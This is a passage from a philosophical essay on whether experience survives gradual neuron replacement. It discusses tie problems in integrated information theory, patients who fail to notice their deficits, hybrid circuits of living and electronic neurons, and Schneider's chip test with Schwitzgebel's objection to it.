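The theory's calculations have not always given a single answer. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, examined IIT 3.0, the 2014 version. It selects one cause and one effect for each group of units by finding the highest value of a measure called φ. Several candidates often tie, and the theory gave no general rule for choosing among them. The choice matters because later steps use the whole probability distribution that comes with the chosen cause or effect.

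Their simplest example is a system of two logic gates. One turns on if both gates were on, and the other if at least one was. In a simplified calculation, Φ can be 5/36 or 5/72, depending on which of the tied candidates is chosen. The full calculation allows 83 values, including zero.

Hanson and Walker then recalculated Φ for ten small systems, mostly from published studies. Only one system, a pair of units that copy each other like neurons A and B, had a single value. A three-unit model of cell division in yeast had 244 values between 0 and 0.83, and an earlier study had published one of them, 0.09. For three of the ten systems, zero and positive values were equally valid, so IIT 3.0 could not determine whether those systems were conscious. An earlier paper, *Computing Integrated Information* (2016), had pointed out that ties leave both the amount and the quality of an experience undetermined.

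This resembles vagueness as supervaluationists understand it. Each way of breaking the ties could count as an acceptable place to draw the line, and the two logic gates would then be a borderline case of consciousness. But this would not produce the indeterminacy Mogensen needs in neuron replacement, because ties come largely from symmetries in a system's wiring, and a half-replaced brain need not have more of these than a living one.

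Hanson and Walker argue that ties become more common as systems grow, because candidate causes come to outnumber possible φ values, but they overcount the candidates. They compare n! candidates with at most n⁴ values, where n is the number of states. The candidates are subsets of the units, so there are far fewer than n!. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states but only 1,023 nonempty subsets, compared with up to about a trillion (1,024⁴) values. Ties may still be common in large symmetrical systems, but this argument does not show that they are unavoidable in a brain.

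### Ties in the current version

IIT 4.0 removes most of the problem by changing the order of the calculation. IIT 3.0 determined the causes and effects of every group of units before testing whether the system was integrated, so a tie among those causes or effects could make it indeterminate whether the system had an experience. IIT 4.0 first uses φs to identify the complexes, so such ties can affect only what the experience is like and how rich it is.

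The preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* also gives rules for the ties that remain. If two possible causes or effects tie, the rule is to choose the one that gives the system the higher Φ, on the principle that what exists is what exists the most. If structures still tie after that, they should generally be identical from the system's own point of view, according to the paper. Critics could question that principle, since earlier proposals favoured the largest candidate, the smallest, or none at all, but each rule is a way of getting a definite answer.

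When two overlapping sets tie for the highest φs, neither is a complex, and the complex is instead the set with the next highest φs that isn't tied. If an exact tie occurred during neuron replacement, a third set would therefore have the experience, perhaps for a single step of the operation, and it would still be clear which neurons had it. Such ties should be extremely rare in real brains, where connections differ slightly in strength.

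Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, shows that the rule can give definite results for arbitrarily large systems. He arranges on-off units in a ring, where each unit turns on when an odd number of units among itself and the next two are on. If the ring has at least eight units and their number is not a multiple of three, the φs of the ring is above 4 in every state, while the φs of every smaller set is below 4. The ring is therefore always a complex. Mayeux checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step. He notes that tied causes and effects can still change Φ, and that integrated information can jump after a small change in wiring. The sudden break-up of a complex during replacement would be a jump of this kind, with a definite answer before and after it.

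### Who can use the reply

Mogensen's reply works best for someone who thinks that experience requires living tissue and that the whole of an experience is more fundamental than its parts (holism). The tissue need not be neural, since "biological" is also vague. Searle accepts holism but rejects borderline experience, so a theory like his could use only the version of the reply that has a sharp line. Ned Block, the most prominent defender of a biological theory, favours a local account of visual experience much like Lamme's, so he cannot rely on holism. He instead rejects Chalmers's assumptions about introspection.

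Causal-structure theorists gain much less from indeterminacy. If a theory says that experience requires physical feedback, it may be vague how much feedback is enough, so some systems could be borderline cases. But unless the theory is also holistic in Mogensen's sense, the surviving neurons can still have a smaller experience of their own, and the woman can be wrong about it. Defenders of IIT therefore have to accept that she is mistaken or explain the mistake away by other means.

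## Observations: patients, artificial neurons and the subject's own report

Defenders of IIT who accept that the woman with the relays is mistaken would have a stronger case if real people made mistakes like hers. Some people with brain damage make nearly the same mistake when they lose their sight, or their awareness of everything on one side, and insist that nothing is wrong.

### Patients who do not notice

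In 1899 the Austrian neurologist Gabriel Anton described Ursula Mercz, a 56-year-old seamstress who was blind because of damage to the back of both halves of her brain. She did not seem to know that she was blind, although she knew that she had trouble finding words. Doctors now call this condition Anton's syndrome. Patients with it may describe things that are not there, walk into furniture, and blame the lighting for their mistakes.

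The French neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word *anosognosia* in 1914 for the failure of some patients to acknowledge that they were paralysed on the left side. When a doctor asks such a patient to raise both arms, she may raise one and say she has raised both. Doctors now use the word for unawareness of many kinds of deficit, including blindness.

In unilateral neglect, which usually follows a stroke in the right half of the brain, people stop noticing things on their left. They may eat only the right half of a meal and think they have finished. In 1978 the Italian neuropsychologists Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti found that neglect can extend to imagined scenes. They asked two patients to imagine facing Milan's cathedral from the far side of its square, and the patients mostly named buildings on the right. When the patients then imagined looking back from the cathedral,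 they named buildings they had omitted before, which were now on their right, and omitted the ones now on their left. This showed that they remembered both sides of the square.

In 1988, John Marshall and Peter Halligan published a case showing that some processing can survive the loss of awareness. They showed a woman with neglect two drawings of a house, identical except that flames came out of the left side of one. She said the houses were the same, but when asked which she would rather live in, she usually chose the one that was not on fire. The flames influenced her choice although she could not report them. By contrast, Joe, in Chalmers's story, correctly reports every difference, including those that are no longer in his experience.

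Glaucoma, which slowly damages the nerve from the eye to the brain, may be the best match for the losses IIT predicts. People with glaucoma lose patches of their visual field, often over years, and many notice nothing until the disease is advanced, even though they are not confused or delusional. They do not experience a gap where the missing patch was, much as people with healthy eyes do not notice the blind spot in each eye.

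So people can lose part of their experience without noticing, and some of them still reason well. In all these cases, though, they also lose some function.

| Person | Does behaviour reveal the loss? | Can the person find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with Anton's syndrome | Yes, she cannot say what is in front of her | Not while the denial lasts |
| Patient with neglect | Yes, she misses things on the left | Sometimes, when someone directs her attention there |
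| Patient with glaucoma | Yes, on a test of the visual field | Yes, from the same test |
| Woman with relays | No | Only from a scan and a theory |

Doctors discovered these conditions because the patients' behaviour did not fit what they said. If a disease removed experience and left every function intact, nobody would have reason to suspect it. Its absence from medical textbooks is therefore not evidence against fading qualia.

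It is also unclear what patients with Anton's syndrome experience. Some may be mistaking vivid mental images for sight. If so, they are having visual experiences, as they believe, and their mistake is to think that they see the room. Chalmers says only that such patients likely have no visual experiences.

Chalmers's main reply is that the patients are not fully rational. Once the mechanisms that form beliefs have broken down, he says, a patient might believe anything, even that he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly, draws reasonable conclusions and doesn't make up stories to cover his failures. Chalmers therefore limits his claim to rational subjects whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired.

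The appeal to irrationality fits some patients better than others. Mercz was wrong about her sight but right about her speech, which suggests a fault in how she monitored one ability rather than a general collapse of reason. People with glaucoma have no fault in their reasoning. Chalmers could say that they lack information, because their eyes no longer send the signals that would reveal the gap in their vision, and that this is also a functional change. That seems right, and it is a better reply because it applies to all the patients.

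The patients cannot settle the dispute, because in Joe's case Chalmers counts only functional faults as faults, while Ned Block counts the loss of experience itself as one. Block adds, in a 2023 book that Schwitzgebel quotes, that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". The patients do undermine the popular form of the argument, in which anyone whose experience was fading would have to notice.

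### Artificial neurons in living circuits

The thought experiment assumes that an artificial part can take over from a living neuron. Experimenters have done this on a very small scale, mostly in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Its cells are few and well known, and its regular rhythm makes it easy to see whether the circuit is working.

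The basic method is the dynamic clamp. An electrode measures the voltage across a living cell's membrane, a computer calculates the current that a missing part would produce at that voltage, and the electrode injects that current into the cell. The cycle then repeats. The missing part can be a synapse, an ion channel or a whole neuron. *Blue plaque review series*, a review of the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown's work on rhythm, describes how Sharp and colleagues used the method on pairs of living cells from a crab. They added computer-simulated synapses through which each cell inhibited the other, and a simulated current that makes a silenced cell recover. The two cells then fired in alternation.

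In the early 1990s Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues, in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, reported adding a whole computed neuron. They modelled a cell called LP, using measurements from crabs, and ran the model on a signal-processing board in a desktop computer, updating it every 0.7 milliseconds. They connected the model to a living cell in a lobster's ganglion so that each inhibited the other, and adjusted it until it fired at the same point in the rhythm as the lobster's own LP cell.

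They then increased one of the model's currents. The model fired more spikes in each burst, which delayed the living cell's next burst and slowed the cycle. In another experiment they connected the model to two living cells at once, and the same kind of signal affected them differently because they were in different states. The living and computed parts influenced each other, as the thought experiment requires. But the lobster's LP cell stayed in place throughout, so the model did not replace it.

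UCSD (1999) announced that physicists and biologists at the University of California, San Diego had removed crucial cells from a group of 14 lobster neurons, which disturbed the group's rhythm, and had restored the normal rhythm by connecting an electronic neuron made from $7.50 worth of parts. The team had found that it could capture a cell's behaviour with three variables instead of the hundreds involved in its detailed biology. UCSD called the experiment the first time that artificial and living neurons had worked together in a network. Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues had already joined the two, but using an electronic cell to take over from missing ones was new. The announcement gives no figures for how closely the restored rhythm matched the original.

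The team planned to replace the remaining cells one at a time, which would have been gradual neuron replacement on a small scale. Szucs, Varona and colleagues published work on such mixed circuits the following year in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (2000).

*Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, a related paper by Pinto, Varona and colleagues, explains what these researchers meant by a match. Their circuit follows four equations, one for the cell's voltage, one for a fast current and two for slower processes. They built it from analog components, in which voltages vary continuously, partly because a digital version would have needed converters to communicate with living cells. They could adjust the shape of its spikes to resemble those of a particular living neuron.

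Isolated cells of this kind are chaotic, so two that start in almost the same state soon behave differently. The electronic components also varied by about 5 percent from their intended values, so no electronic neuron could match a living one spike by spike for long. Pinto and colleagues instead compared how pairs synchronized as the connection between them grew stronger. Electronic and living pairs agreed well in their general pattern, but there were too few measurements of living pairs to check the finer details.

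Chalmers's chip always gives the output that its neuron would have given. If the neuron is chaotic, even the smallest error would eventually violate this condition. Another neuron of the same type would often fail it too. A functionalist can instead require a functional equivalent to give each output with the same probability as the neuron. This version is also compatible with IIT, whose tables already list probabilities.

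Living cells may also react to an artificial neuron. Prinz and Marder, in *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, added a model neuron that slowed the rhythm of a lobster's neural circuit, and over several hours the living part of the circuit sped up again. A mismatch undetectable in the first minute could therefore change the surviving neurons by the end of the day. In the thought experiment, the surviving neurons never change in this way because each substitute is perfect from the start.

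Perfect artificial substitutes are a long way off, even for single cells. Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons*, note that models and living cells generally differ in voltage range and speed, so experimenters have to rescale the signals sent in both directions. Doing this by hand is slow, and the living cells survive for only a limited time.

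Some hybrid circuits are closer to the systems involved in human vision. According to *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, Le Masson and colleagues connected digital and analog model neurons to living cells from the lateral geniculate nucleus, which passes signals from the eyes to the cortex. They found that inhibition feeding back onto those cells could cut the cortex off from sensory input, as in sleep. Here too the artificial neurons helped to explain a circuit, but there was no subject who could report an experience.

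Newer devices imitate the physics of neurons more closely. In 2025 Jun Yao's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst described an artificial neuron made with bacterial protein nanowires. It works at about a tenth of a volt, close to the voltage of a living cell. Joshua Yang's group at the University of Southern California described one in which silver ions move through a solid, much as other ions move through a neuron's membrane. Such devices may make neuromorphic replacement easier, but neither group used its device to replace a neuron in a working brain.

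These experiments support one assumption of the thought experiment, that a circuit can keep working when something quite different takes over a cell's job. They do not show whether a substitute could do everything a cell does.

### Could any chip be good enough?

Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that probably no artificial replacement could do everything a neuron does. Neurons do more than add up their inputs and either fire or not, which is how functionalists often picture them. They also signal in slower and more diffuse ways, change their own structure, and depend on neighbouring cells that are not neurons. Evolution built these processes on top of one another, so the same molecule may supply energy and carry a signal. Because each part does so many jobs, very few materials could do them all.

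Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) borrows the example of nitric oxide. This chemical carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, so it is not confined to synapses, and a chip would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Seth also cites a 2023 study suggesting that some spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of harmful by-products of its own metabolism. A chip has no such by-products, so to fire at the right moments it would have to calculate the chemistry of the cell it replaced.

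Even if a computer can calculate anything a neuron does by simulating its chemistry, it may not be able to do so fast enough in the space available. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Speed matters because a thought or an action depends on its parts happening at the right moment.

In the informal essay *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Parra (2025) makes a similar argument about the brain's electric fields, which affect many cells almost at once. He compares a slow emulation to a self-driving car that recognizes pedestrians correctly but takes seconds to do it. Mitchell Porter comments on the essay that such processes do not challenge the computational theory of mind, because they only call for a somewhat more detailed simulation. Parra replies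 that "a little more" detail may turn out to be a great deal. Porter is right that the need for extra detail does not refute functionalism, but Parra's point about time still holds if that detail makes the simulation too slow to exchange signals with living cells.

Even a silicon circuit can be hard to copy. Seth describes how Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary method to configure reprogrammable chips, keeping the versions that worked best. Some of the resulting circuits relied on how far certain components were from the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Copying the wiring diagram onto another chip would therefore not have reproduced what the circuit did. Seth thinks brains depend on such physical details much more.

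Seth acknowledges that none of this proves equivalents are impossible. Cao is neutral or even optimistic about copying very specific abilities under controlled conditions. Keeping a stomach rhythm going for an hour is such an ability, so the lobster experiments are compatible with her view. She also notes that neurons in a dish or a slice of tissue often behave differently from neurons in an animal, so a chip that matched a cell in the laboratory might not match it in a living brain.

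Seth mentions methods that might let researchers measure how much detail matters, by testing whether knowing the fine detail of a system improves predictions about its large-scale behaviour. In a properly working computer it does not, because engineers designed the hardware so that programmers could ignore its fine detail. If the same were true of neurons, a coarse substitute might be good enough, but Cao's argument gives a reason to expect that neurons are different.

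### What the doubts leave standing

Cao says her argument is compatible with the principle of organizational invariance, and she seems to be right, because if her argument is correct, the principle would have no silicon cases to apply to.

The effect on the dispute over IIT is larger. Critics object to IIT because it implies that an emulating replacement would leave a rational person deeply mistaken about her own experience. If the laws of nature rule out such a replacement, IIT doesn't imply this about anyone who could exist. Its defenders might then say that the woman with the relays is as irrelevant as a person who travels faster than light. Seth makes this kind of argument about neuron replacement in general and about dancing qualia. He argues that we learn little about our world by imagining something that its laws probably forbid.

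But scientists do learn from impossible cases. No surface is free of friction, but imagining a frictionless one helps physics students understand motion, because real surfaces can come as close to it as we like. The question is whether real substitutes could come close enough to a perfect one that the woman's mistake would be nearly as large.

They probably could, because an imperfect chip would cause the wrong kind of errors. If the relays ignored nitric oxide, the woman might become forgetful or take longer to name the tomato's colour, but there is no reason to think she would accurately report that the redness was going. According to IIT, her experience shrinks because the surviving neurons no longer act directly on enough of one another, and losing a chemical signal would not make her aware of that. If the relays worked well enough for her to keep seeming sensible, she would still describe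 colours she did not experience. The objection from error therefore applies unless every possible emulation would cause gross damage.

Damage on that scale would also weaken the case for IIT's own account of how brains differ from computers. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two views that people often confuse. On the first, a system made of the wrong material can't do what a conscious being does. On the second, a system could seem conscious from the outside but lack the low-level processes that experience requires. Schwitzgebel considers the first view speculative but thinks nobody can entirely rule it out. Cao's argument belongs with the first view. IIT is closer to the second, since it implies that a computer could behave as we do and experience next to nothing. A defender of IIT who uses Cao's argument to dismiss the awkward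 case therefore concedes that nobody could build such a computer, which is one of the theory's most distinctive examples.

IIT's prediction about the outside computer depends on how the computer's hardware is connected, so a poor simulation of a brain would have as little of the person's experience as a perfect one. The theory's prediction that experience would survive neuromorphic replacement, however, requires artificial neurons that respond as the living ones would have, including to diffusing chemicals if those change how the neurons affect one another. Imperfect neuromorphic parts might give the woman a somewhat different cause-effect structure, and nobody can yet calculate how different.

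Campero and colleagues distinguish challenges that make digital consciousness improbable from stronger ones that make it impossible. Cao's argument has mostly been about probability, and its strength depends on future discoveries about neurons. IIT's claim about conventional computers does not depend on what biologists discover about nitric oxide.

### The chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a "chip test" that would rely on the subject's own report, if artificial parts ever become good enough. Surgeons would replace parts of a volunteer's brain with chips, one at a time, and after each operation she would examine her own experience and report whether any of it had gone. Losing some of it would mean that the chips were the wrong kind of thing to support experience, while keeping all of it would be evidence that they could.

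The test is appealing because the volunteer can observe her own experience in a way no one else can. David Billy Udell and Schwitzgebel object that it cannot persuade the people it is meant for, because anyone who needs the test already doubts what a silicon brain says about itself. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, raises this objection, the audience problem, against Chalmers as well.

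Suppose the replacement takes 100 steps. Someone who distrusts the volunteer's report after step 100 has no good reason to trust her report after step 99, when only one small part of her old brain remains. The same problem arises at earlier steps. Suppose the doubter thinks that, if silicon cannot support experience, the volunteer's experience would certainly be gone by step 60, but is unsure about step 55. A doubter who distrusts the report at step 60 has no clear reason to accept a nearly identical report from a nearly identical brain at step 55. Yet the test depends on trusting reports from around step 55, because that is when the experience would be fading.

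We could trust an unaltered person's reports and extend that trust forwards through the replacements, or distrust the silicon brain's reports and extend that distrust backwards. Schwitzgebel argues that nothing in the set-up favours either direction. Claiming that introspection never errs would not justify trusting the later reports, because a doubter could still ask whether the volunteer at step 55 is introspecting or only producing the words that introspection used to produce.

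If the chips are exact equivalents, the objection is decisive against the chip test, because the volunteer will report no change whether her experience continues or disappears. Her report therefore gives the surgeon no new information. Switching her back to living neurons would not help, since she would remember the operation as uneventful in both cases.

This objection is less decisive against Chalmers. His argument relies only on the premise that a conscious person with nothing functionally wrong could not be so badly mistaken about his experience, not on Joe's report. Schwitzgebel can say that someone who doubts silicon consciousness already accepts that a silicon brain could sincerely seem to report experiences and have none, so a similar failure halfway through the replacement should not surprise her. But as Chalmers observes, there may be nobody in the silicon brain to be mistaken,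 while halfway through there is somebody. This reply also does not explain why her doubts were reasonable. Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers that the material probably does not matter, but for a different reason. Many intelligent species of very different construction probably exist in the universe, and he finds it unlikely that we would happen to be among the few with the right material for consciousness.

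If Cao is right, real chips would be imperfect, and the volunteer's reports could change. Suppose she says after step 20 that the left half of the room has gone dark. Her report would be a good reason for the surgeon to take the chips out, but it could not decide between functionalism and IIT. A change in what she says requires a change in how her brain works, so her report shows that the chips failed to do the neurons' job. A functionalist and an IIT theorist would both expect her to lose experience in that case.

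A volunteer's failure to report a loss would not be reliable evidence that her experience was intact either. Mercz did not report that she was blind, and people with glaucoma do not report the missing patches in their vision. A volunteer whose faulty chips had damaged her visual areas might say that she was fine, like a patient with Anton's syndrome. Surgeons would therefore have to test her sight as well as ask about it, and a test of sight measures function. The chip test could help engineers find and reject bad chips, but it could not show that chips that passed every functional test preserved experience.

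The same difficulty underlies a wider objection to causal-structure theories, the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog published in 2019. Scientists study consciousness largely by comparing what people report with what their brains are doing. IIT implies that the unrolled, feed-forward counterpart of a brain would give the same reports but experience nothing. Scientists who accept its reports as evidence of experience therefore have evidence against IIT. If they reject the reports, Doerig and colleagues argue, reports can no longer test the theory at all, so theories of this kind are either false or beyond the reach of science. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that a science of consciousness does not have to treat reports from all systems alike. Researchers can start from their own experience, develop a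 theory using people whose brains resemble theirs, and then apply it to unfamiliar systems whose reports they have no independent reason to trust. This is a reasonable way to test IIT against sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury, where reports and causal structure change together. Neuron replacement, however, is designed to keep reports the same while causal structure changes. An IIT theorist could give the volunteer only a prediction based on evidence from other people, and her own report could neither confirm nor refute it.
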